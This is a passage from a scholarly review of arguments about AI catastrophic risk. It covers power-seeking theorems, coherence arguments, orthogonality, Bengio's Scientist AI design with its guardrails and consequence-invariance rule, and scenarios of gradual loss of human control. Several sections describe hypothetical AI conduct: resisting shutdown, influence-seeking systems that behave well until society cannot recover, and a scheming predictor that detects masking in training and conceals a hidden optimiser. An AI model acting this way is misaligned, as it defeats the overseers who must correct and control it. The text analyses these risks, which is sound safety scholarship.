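With 99 final states available, the share is 99%.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If each reward in the tree is a random number between 0 and 1, switching off yields 0.5 on average. Staying on lets the agent take the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75, so staying on leads to a state with more power.

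They prove that if one state offers all the options of another, perhaps under different names, and possibly more, then the first state has more power under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second does. Under some further conditions, moving to the first state is also the best move under at least as many arrangements as moving to the second. These results hold however much the agent cares about the future compared with the present.

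The theorem is about which policies score best, regardless of how anyone finds them. A blind search through lookup tables, which list a response to each situation and predict nothing, could find the same policy as a careful planner. A defender of the hard version can therefore use the theorem too. It gives a reason why a search without goals of its own might favour results that keep options open, at least if the search is over policies that act in the world.

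### From keeping options open to taking over

Neither version gets from the theorem to catastrophe without several more steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

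Thorstad would find more money useful, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The first claim doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third. Most people want to be paid for their work, but very few want to control the world.

The bank example is largely consistent with Carlsmith's cheque example, because robbing a bank harms people and picking up the cheque doesn't. People take power when doing so sacrifices little that they value, so whether an AI would take power depends heavily on how much weight it gives to harming humans.

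Thorstad's first objection to Turner and colleagues is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seizing power. They suggest that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but only as a conjecture. Keeping options open might even favour leaving people alone. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

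For his second objection, he imagines that instead of switching off, the agent can enter Dreamland, a network of harmless states such as counting different numbers of sheep, and never leave. If the agent could settle in any of 30 states in Dreamland or three in the outside world (A, B and C), the calculation above favours Dreamland in 30 out of 33 cases, or about 91%. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, we should then expect most agents to enter Dreamland and stay there.

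A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it gives up the method of counting states. If 30 states can count as one, we can infer little from the number of states about what an agent will do until we know how it values them.

The third objection is that real goals don't come from assigning rewards to outcomes at random. Suppose someone could help an old woman across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. A crime comes first in three-quarters of the possible rankings of these options. That doesn't mean three-quarters of people would choose a crime, because upbringing and moral learning don't produce values at random. Neither Turner and colleagues' model nor Bensinger's random-plan argument includes learning or training, so neither can show how likely any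 particular ranking is.

Thorstad is less convincing about what training will produce. He argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a crude goal regardless of the harm, and illustrates this with a conversation he had with OpenAI's GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

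The conversation shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes it, but Carlsmith's third premise is about which objectives guide a system's actions. A system could know what people want while pursuing something else. Thorstad makes a good point, however, about the size of the error. An AI that slightly overvalues green tea is technically misaligned, but nobody should expect it to overthrow humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also criticised power-seeking arguments.

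### Does avoiding losses make an agent a maximiser?

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons to expect strongly goal-directed AI relies on theorems about coherent choice. Suppose someone prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds, and will pay £10 for each move to a city they prefer. Starting in Hull, they pay to move to York, then to Leeds, then back to Hull, and end up £30 poorer.

The theorems show that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, including that they never go round in a circle, it acts as if it gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and maximises the average:

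expected utility = the sum, over all outcomes, of probability × utility

The argument is that very capable AIs won't let anyone drain their resources like this, so they will act as utility maximisers. For many utility functions, a maximiser has a reason to control everything that might affect the result.

Rohin Shah replies in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch is no threat to anyone, yet it perfectly maximises the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. To predict power-seeking, we have to assume that the utility depends on something simpler, such as money or paperclips. That may be a fair assumption about systems that developers train to get results, but it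 doesn't follow from coherence.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. For example, an agent might have no preference between a job in Leeds and a job in York, and still have none if the Leeds job paid £100 less. It could then lose £100 by swapping the original Leeds job for the York job, and the York job for the worse-paid Leeds job. But it can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It can follow this rule without deciding how Leeds compares with York, so it needn't act as if it had given each job a number.

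Adam Bales also concludes, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, that the argument from avoiding losses to maximising utility fails. The argument also faces a practical difficulty, because an agent with circular preferences loses money only if somebody offers it the right trades, which may never happen.

Even an agent that tries to become coherent may not succeed. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace thinks such failed attempts are probably rarer than successful ones, but doesn't know how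 much rarer.

These replies weaken the theorems as a reason to expect dangerous AI, but they weaken Carlsmith's argument much less, because he deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation. His APS systems only have to plan well enough that we can predict their behaviour by treating them as planners.

### How goal-directed does a system have to be?

Grace's main objection is that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of systems. A thermostat is at one end. A better thermostat might predict the weather and open the windows. A far more goal-directed system would do anything to keep the room at the right temperature, including paying for research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Most goals are deadly only in something close to this last system, because it looks for every opportunity to achieve its goal.

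No physical system can maximise utility perfectly, since the calculations are too hard. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser, including humans. The weakest pseudo-agents could still be very useful. A household robot might reliably tidy the house by following an enormous list of rules, such as going north if it is in the hallway. It would have no reason to look for strange new ways to get a tidy house, and nothing would push it to become more coherent.

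Companies may not want to go much further than that. If strong maximisers cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, milder versions should cause smaller problems that customers notice. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace offers this only as minor evidence. She concedes that companies will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

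She describes a future in which AIs trade shares, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable. They forecast markets and make strategic plans, but don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because developers never designed them to do that. Even if every argument for increasing goal-directedness is correct, AIs might not become goal-directed enough to be dangerous.

The best answer to Grace is that useful autonomous work needs a good deal of goal-directedness. An AI that has to keep a company's website running for a year might face a bankrupt supplier, an expired password and an attacker who finds a flaw nobody knew about. A fixed list of rules can't cover every such problem, so the system has to find new ways of reaching its goal. More money, wider access to the company's computers and protection against being switched off would all help, and the system could recognise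 this without being a perfect maximiser.

Since Grace wrote, companies have moved quickly towards systems that work on long tasks, as METR's measurements show. This makes Carlsmith's second premise look stronger than it did in 2021. Grace also sketched a future in which most demand was for systems like GPT or DALL-E (OpenAI's image generator), which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. That future now looks less likely.

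Her point about strength matters for the later premises. A system can be good at getting round an expired password without ever considering a plan to disable its owners. Carlsmith accepts that training might produce a planner that pursues a bad goal but ignores plans for gaining power. He doubts this would be easy, because the system would understand how power could help and would have to keep overlooking it. A planner could also consider such plans and reject them because it cares about the people they would harm. Thorstad thinks ordinary training would probably produce a superintelligent system that does this. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that it would be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power than to build ones that would but are still attractive to use.

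## Intelligence without agency: the superintelligence argument and the Scientist AI proposal

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that plan, but an older argument puts more weight on intelligence. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also design better machines. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first machine to surpass people in this way the last invention they would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

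Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field. It might think much faster than a person, consist of many minds working together, or think better. His definition leaves open whether it would be conscious.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, often makes the simpler point that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. The exception he usually gives is a baby, which can control its mother because evolution made her want to look after it. But mothers have goals, as do the humans who decide the fate of chimpanzees, so these comparisons can't show whether control comes from intelligence, agency or both. To find out, we would need an example of something that has no goals but is far more intelligent than people.

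### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument's conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. For example, a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life and stop.

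| Kind of intelligence | Compatible with any goal? | Enough to escape human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Yes | Doubtful |
| General | Doubtful | Yes |

They doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough to make a system dangerous, and use AlphaGo as an example. To become dangerous, AlphaGo would have to step outside the "frame" of the board. The chess computer in Omohundro's example does this when it infers that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help it play better.

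Müller and Cannon reply with the example of a vastly improved AlphaGo that can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off. They argue that a system able to think this far beyond the game has become generally intelligent, and they see no reason why it couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

They argue only that the standard argument from superintelligence doesn't establish an existential risk from AI. They allow that a highly capable instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this might be a catastrophic risk.

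### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by that same goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could consider switching to preserving ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and so would nearly always keep the one it has.

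There are exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across, but promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine agrees to care about ecosystems. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the claim is false, and greater intelligence makes the system less likely to accept it, just as it makes a system less likely to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese.

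This answers most of the objection. One of Müller and Cannon's illustrations also supports Häggström. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier following orders, and general intelligence to a general who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general takes a much wider view than the soldier but never questions the aim of winning the war, and the standard argument requires only this combination of a wide view and a fixed aim. Bales and colleagues add that people have threatened large parts of humanity without the ethical self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of a general intelligence.

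The reply is weaker if the AI has no clear final goal to consult. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. An AI that absorbed its goals from human writing might be just as confused, and reflection might then change its goals. That would support Müller and Cannon's claim that arbitrary goals are unstable, but the new goals wouldn't have to be better.

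Häggström concedes that his argument fails if three contested claims about ethics are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. If the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 10%, a 20% chance that the Tall Order is true and that objective morality protects people would reduce the risk only to 8%. Objective morality might also not protect people. If it required maximising pleasure, an AI might replace us with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than we do.

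Häggström's defence of the argument also shows how much it depends on agency. A machine without a goal has nothing to protect, and orthogonality doesn't imply that intelligence brings a goal. At least in this form, the superintelligence argument is therefore a soft version that needs both intelligence and agency.

### Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth

Good's intelligence explosion is a separate claim. David Chalmers bases his version on the proportionality thesis, the idea that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows about 117-fold over 50 generations. If the first gain is 10% but each later percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the previous one, capability levels off at about 2.65 times its starting level.

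Bostrom's version compares the effort going into AI with the difficulty of improving it further:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Here "optimisation power" means effort weighted by its quality, not a number of bits. "Recalcitrance" is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Bostrom expects rapid growth after "crossover", the point at which AI systems themselves supply most of the effort, because each improvement then increases the effort available for the next.

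According to Bales and colleagues, Thorstad argued in 2022 that Chalmers gives too little reason to believe the proportionality thesis, and that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are either unconvincing or not enough for an intelligence explosion. Like several other critics, he also expected growth in AI capabilities to level off soon.

Bales and colleagues don't think either side has made a fully convincing case. If we can only rank systems by intelligence, it makes no sense to say that one is 10% more intelligent than another, and the proportionality thesis can't be stated. On the other hand, the thesis only has to hold long enough to produce systems far beyond human level, and each gain could take years of trial and error.

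METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete are evidence against AI progress levelling off early, and its study of Anthropic suggests that the kind of feedback Good described has begun.

Neither finding shows that growth will run away. Companies were also spending more on computing, so not all the progress came from AI improving AI. Doubling the speed of research once doesn't show that doubling it again will be as easy, and Thorstad and Chalmers disagree about whether it will be.

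The danger may not depend on an intelligence explosion. Bales and colleagues suggest replacing "superintelligence" with "supercapability", meaning great skill at tasks that are useful for gaining power. A system could become supercapable through decades of steady progress. Slower progress would give people more time to respond, but a supercapable agent with the wrong goal would still be dangerous.

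### How a Scientist AI would work

The Scientist AI would provide the comparison that Hinton's examples lack. Its leading proponent is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio co-wrote, describes the design. The system is meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, which predict that an apple will fall regardless of who is beneath it.

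The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect and weighs them against the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. It averages over the theories instead of choosing one. A theory gains weight if it is short and if it makes the observed data likely:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

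Suppose a factory's boiler keeps shutting down. One theory blames a faulty sensor and another blames a blocked pipe. The blocked-pipe theory takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the weight, but it makes the observed shutdowns eight times as likely. It therefore ends up with two-thirds of the weight, and the sensor theory with one-third. If the risk of an explosion on restarting the boiler is 1% with a faulty sensor and 40% with a blocked pipe, the answer is:

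(1/3 × 1%) + (2/3 × 40%) = 27%

A network trained in the ordinary way might settle on one theory and output either 1% or 40%. Averaging across the theories means the higher estimate still counts while the evidence is incomplete.

The system also has to learn from human writing without copying the writers' goals. A language model learns what someone would probably write next, and that person may be lying or trying to get something. For a Scientist AI, developers would convert a sentence that states X into the record "someone wrote X". The truth of X is one possible cause of that record, and the writer's motives are another. A user can then ask whether X is true, not just whether people say it is. According to *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

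Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it believes and not just what people would say. The Scientist AI needs only a partial solution, but it needs a reliable way to separate records of claims from facts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) list the requirements for doing this but don't provide a finished algorithm. They also assume that the distinction will carry over to subjects such as politics, where most of the data consists of people's claims.

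### Would it be dangerous?

If agency is the source of the danger, a Scientist AI should be safe as long as it has no goals, because it would have no reason to deceive anyone or avoid being switched off. If intelligence alone is the source, we should worry about it even without goals. But a system that only reports probabilities can harm people only if its answers influence someone. Greater intelligence would make it more useful to people with bad aims, who might use it to design a weapon or tailor propaganda, but the danger would then come from their misuse of the system rather than from its intelligence alone.

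The hard version is more difficult to rule out. Training a Scientist AI is a strong optimisation process, but its target is an accurate account of a fixed set of data. A small error in reaching that target produces a wrong probability rather than a plan to seize resources. The predictor becomes dangerous when someone uses it to search for plans. Limiting its answers to probabilities wouldn't prevent this, because a user could recover a 1,000-bit plan by asking 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each bit, if the predictor could answer them. If the questions were about the plan most likely to achieve some very hard goal, the answers could describe the kind of plan that Bensinger fears.

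Screening the plans for harm helps, but searching many plans for the most effective one can defeat the screening, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, and the screening misses 1% of harmful plans. A randomly drawn plan that passes has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. Now suppose a program screens a million plans and keeps the one that best achieves the user's goal. About ten harmful plans will pass, and if doing harm makes plans more effective, the program may well choose one of them.

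Bengio and his co-authors anticipated this problem in 2025. They warned that asking for plans could bring back dangerous subgoals even without a reward, and that a goal that is hard to achieve safely might push the system towards loopholes in its safety rules. They propose blocking any plan that is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible reading of those rules. This makes loopholes rarer, but a large enough search could still find those that remain.

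A Scientist AI would therefore separate the hard and soft versions better than any existing system. If it worked as intended, the danger the hard version describes would depend on what people asked for and whether they acted on the answers. Asking about a drug's side effects would be much less risky than asking for the most effective way to end all disease.

### Keeping goals out of training

Bengio and his co-authors try to prevent agency from arising by accident. Reinforcement learning can reward a system for changing the world, whereas training a Scientist AI would change only the numbers inside its network. Every question would have a single correct answer, given the data and the probabilities initially assigned to theories, so a fully trained system could not choose an answer based on its effects. The system would also keep no memory between questions, making a long-running scheme harder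 to sustain.

The most important safeguard is what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. It forbids developers to choose or adjust a predictor because of what its answers caused after release. They fix the data before training and compare versions of the predictor only on that data. They may include the observed effects of its answers in the data for a future system, but only as events to explain.

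Ordinary business decisions could break this rule. Suppose a company trains ten predictors, releases them all and keeps the one whose forecasts its customers like best. The company has selected a predictor for its effects on people, even though each one was trained correctly. Bengio and colleagues forbid this, but whether a company obeys depends on its managers as well as its software.

Training might also produce a scheming predictor by chance. In July 2026, LawZero announced a mathematical argument that this is very unlikely. Bengio and colleagues first group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Within each group, some share would be dangerous if networks were set up at random. They call the largest such share R. Training may favour dangerous predictors by accident, and C is the most it can multiply their share within a group. Then:

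chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the upper bound is 1, so the formula provides no guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a dangerous scheme works only if the predictor wrongly classifies 20 actions as safe. If each error has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10^(−20). But if one misunderstanding about poisons causes all 20 errors, the chance is 10%. Neural networks often make related mistakes, so the argument's strength depends on how closely the errors are linked. They exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their guarantee, but a shared misunderstanding could produce a coordinated pattern of errors without any hidden goal.

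They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm. That is a good reason to think training wouldn't select for dangerous predictors, but it doesn't give a value for C. Their theorem assumes a limit on how much training can favour such predictors.

Bengio and colleagues think a random predictor that fits the data would almost certainly be harmless. Bensinger uses similar reasoning about plans but reaches the opposite conclusion, that a random plan that achieves a very hard goal would probably be lethal. Both could be right, because achieving a very hard goal may require power over the world, while fitting data requires only accuracy. But both conclusions depend on what proportion of such predictors are harmless and what proportion of such plans are lethal, and nobody has measured either.

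The network could still contain a hidden optimiser. To make one easier to detect, the design requires the system to state the reasons for its predictions and penalises it if their probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues admit that some of what the network represents might never be put into words. An internal optimiser could then give mostly coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that it would still have to make many coordinated errors, an argument that again depends on the size of R and C.

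LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. One experiment on LawZero's research page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers masked some of the models' internal activity or added random noise to it while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish masking from noise.

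Developers sometimes use this kind of masking in training, so a model might detect that it is being trained. A scheming model could then behave well until its release. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this, and it doesn't test a Scientist AI. But it gives some support to LawZero's strategy of preventing hidden goals from forming, because they may be difficult to catch during training.

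### Predictions that change what happens

Like the oracle that predicts a rise in share prices, a Scientist AI could influence the world without having any goals. Suppose a bank's customers believe whatever a predictor forecasts about it. If the forecast is a 2% chance of failure, they leave their money in the bank and the chance is 2%. If the forecast is 95%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, so rewarding accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should give.

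In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors suggested asking the predictor what would happen if it didn't exist or nobody heard its answer. This removes the choice between the two forecasts, but the answer may be useless to a regulator who needs to know what will happen after the announcement.

The 2026 design is more flexible. The predictor works out what would follow from each possible announcement. Separate software then chooses among the announcements that would be accurate once people heard them, using rules that people write and can inspect. For the bank, a rule that favours the safer outcome would select the 2% forecast. If no announcement would be accurate, the software picks the one that comes closest.

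This is a good answer to the worry that the predictor would secretly choose our future, but it leaves a political problem, because whoever writes the rules decides which self-fulfilling forecasts come true. A system that millions of people trusted could have great influence through such rules, even if every forecast was honest.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Users could also build an agent around the predictor by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the suggested action and reporting the result. Bengio and his co-authors accept that people could do this, deliberately or by accident, and propose using the Scientist AI itself as a guardrail that checks each answer for harm before releasing it.

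In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of staying silent:

excess risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the excess risk is about 0.70. With a limit of 0.5, the system would withhold the answer. An answer that raised the chance from 50% to 60% would add ten times as many percentage points of risk, but its excess risk would be only 0.41, so the system would release it. The same limit can therefore block a small increase in the chance of a rare disaster while allowing a much larger increase when harm is already likely, which makes the choice of limit very important.

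A guardrail also works only while it is in place. A thief who copied the system could remove it, as could an owner who wanted a weapon. Bengio and his co-authors say that technical measures alone can't solve this, and call for laws, security and international treaties. A Scientist AI could therefore be safe in itself and still make the world more dangerous, if it gave reckless people the intelligence they needed to build a powerful agent.

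LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail that monitors other companies' agents. It plans to start by adapting an existing language model, which could be ready sooner than the full design. But existing models learned by imitating people, so this guardrail would lack the full design's main protection. Under the 2025 proposal, a guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would have to keep up with the leading companies.

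That may be the hardest condition to meet. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that critics worry the Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing quickly and is expensive to match. Bengio replies that the new design need not cost more and that developers could build it in stages. He also thinks it might be both more capable and more honest than current systems. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it, but nobody has yet tested his claims by building a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models.

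Until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that companies want agents. Bengio now believes that developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The predictor's honesty would help, because a guardrail that checks whether the agent's plans will hurt anyone needs truthful predictions. But the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor and explicitly excludes the safety of agents built on it. Such an agent would need its own safety argument, covering the goal people gave it and how hard it searched for plans that would pass the guardrail.

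## Loss of human control through an automated economy

People might lose control of the future even if every AI agent had a goal that its owner approved of. They could hand over their work and decisions a little at a time, because each step was profitable for somebody. Most arguments for this possibility don't need an AI that plots against humanity. They also suggest why ordinary people might carry out something that ends in disaster, which is otherwise difficult to explain under the hard version.

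### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tells a two-part story in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part is based on the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign can quickly find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It is much harder to find out whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, and trial and error won't show this. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal.

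Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. To cut the number of reports by 100, the police could prevent about 167 burglaries, or they could make reporting so tedious that victims report only half of them. Both methods reduce reports by the same amount, and the second may be much cheaper. Goodhart's law implies that a strong enough search for ways to reduce reports will tend to find the second method.

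Christiano expects something similar across society. Companies would make more of their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Advisers would persuade investors who wanted to change the world that they had done so, even when they hadn't. People would respond by improving the measures, but this job would eventually become too complicated for them, and they would automate it using further measures. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

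In the first part of Christiano's scenario, human values end up as one weak force among many, which doesn't require anyone to die. The most doubtful step is the claim that people's ability to correct the measures will fall behind. If AI systems also help people understand what is happening, the corrections could keep up.

### Systems that spread their influence

The second part is about behaviour that spreads because it gains influence, as with corrupt officials or companies obsessed with growth. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because doing what developers ask is a good way to gain responsibility. Developers who rewarded systems for seeming honest would also reward dishonest systems that seemed honest.

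Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He finds it reassuring that training modifies successful systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Even so, he thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

At first, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. Humans could also lose control quietly. Generals might give an order one day and find that nothing happened. One reader warned that stories like this lead people to imagine a takeover without robot armies,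 when any effective army would by then consist of robots.

This part relies on agency much more than the first, because a system that behaves well until society can no longer recover has to predict when that point will come. This part therefore resembles Carlsmith's argument about planning agents, although it gives a different reason why they might seek power.

### Critch's production web

Competition between companies plays a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He imagines software that advises managers on making their companies more profitable. Managers discover that it can do almost all their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities start to trade with one another, and with robotic factories that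 can make almost anything. Within a few years, most of the companies' human employees have left with generous retirement packages.

Critch calls this network the production web. It needs nothing from companies outside it, but it sells people many cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that it has harmed anyone. Regulators lose track of what it is doing. By the time people are certain that it threatens them, its facilities are well defended and people depend on them to survive. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but machines don't.

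Critch retells the story with the same ending, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks that automate themselves to avoid being left behind. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it tends to reach the same result whoever performs each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will usually catch up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one person.

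By the same reasoning, correcting or shutting down one AI company might not stop the production web, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure. His three versions of the story illustrate what a robust process would be like, but he chose all three endings, so they aren't evidence that the production web is robust.

### The cost of keeping people in charge

Readers objected that the companies in the story must already be failing their owners, because shareholders need oxygen and a loyal automated manager would warn them and spend money on protecting it. Critch replied that loyalty is a matter of degree. An automated manager might consult its board often at first, until the board decided the meetings were slowing the company down and told it to use its own judgement. Every board might want all the others to stop doing this and still fail to reach an agreement.

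Critics also argued that providing for people would cost a company very little. Suppose two companies start at the same size and grow at yearly rates g and h. After t years:

size of the first ÷ size of the second = ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))^t

Suppose both companies start at the same size and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests everything, so it grows by 10%. The second gives a twentieth of its profits to people, so it grows by 9.5%. After 50 years the first is only 1.26 times as large, and the second still has 44% of their combined business. Suppose instead that the second company reinvests everything too, but waits for people to approve its decisions, which halves its growth to 5%. After 50 years it has only 9% of the combined business.

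On these figures, competition would allow generous payments to people but not slow human decisions. If a loyal AI could decide quickly on people's behalf, people might also keep control with little competitive disadvantage. Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but thought that companies which ignored human values could gain a decisive lead early on. That is possible, but the story includes no estimate of the size of this lead. It also needs an explanation of how losing market share would lead to losing the oxygen supply.

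### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its operators asked. They claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. AI that did most jobs better than humans would end that dependence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without people.

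In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. But AI can work without rest, is cheap to copy, and is subject to fewer rules than human employees. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes AI even more attractive to employers.

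People could grow richer while this happened. Suppose wages make up 60 of an economy's 100 units of income. If total income grows to 1,000 and wages grow to 120, workers earn twice as much as before, but their share falls from 60% to 12%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

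The paper's argument about culture is evolutionary. A practice that ruins the people who follow it tends to disappear along with them, but if AI systems produced and passed on most of culture, a harmful ideology could outlast its victims. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text that later models learned from. Other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows only the beginning of the process, since it did little harm and spread largely because people found it interesting.

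Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used automated police would depend much less on its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to find out what the law was.

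Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would come to depend on their government for money as it stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

### Would people notice and change course?

The main objection is that people would have capable, loyal AI advisers. Voters and ministers could ask where current policies were leading, and shareholders could ask whether a company still served them. As long as people kept their legal powers, they could change the law, go to court or replace management. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerged. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent,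 and an aligned AI might give them more effective control over events. Its rough guess is that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

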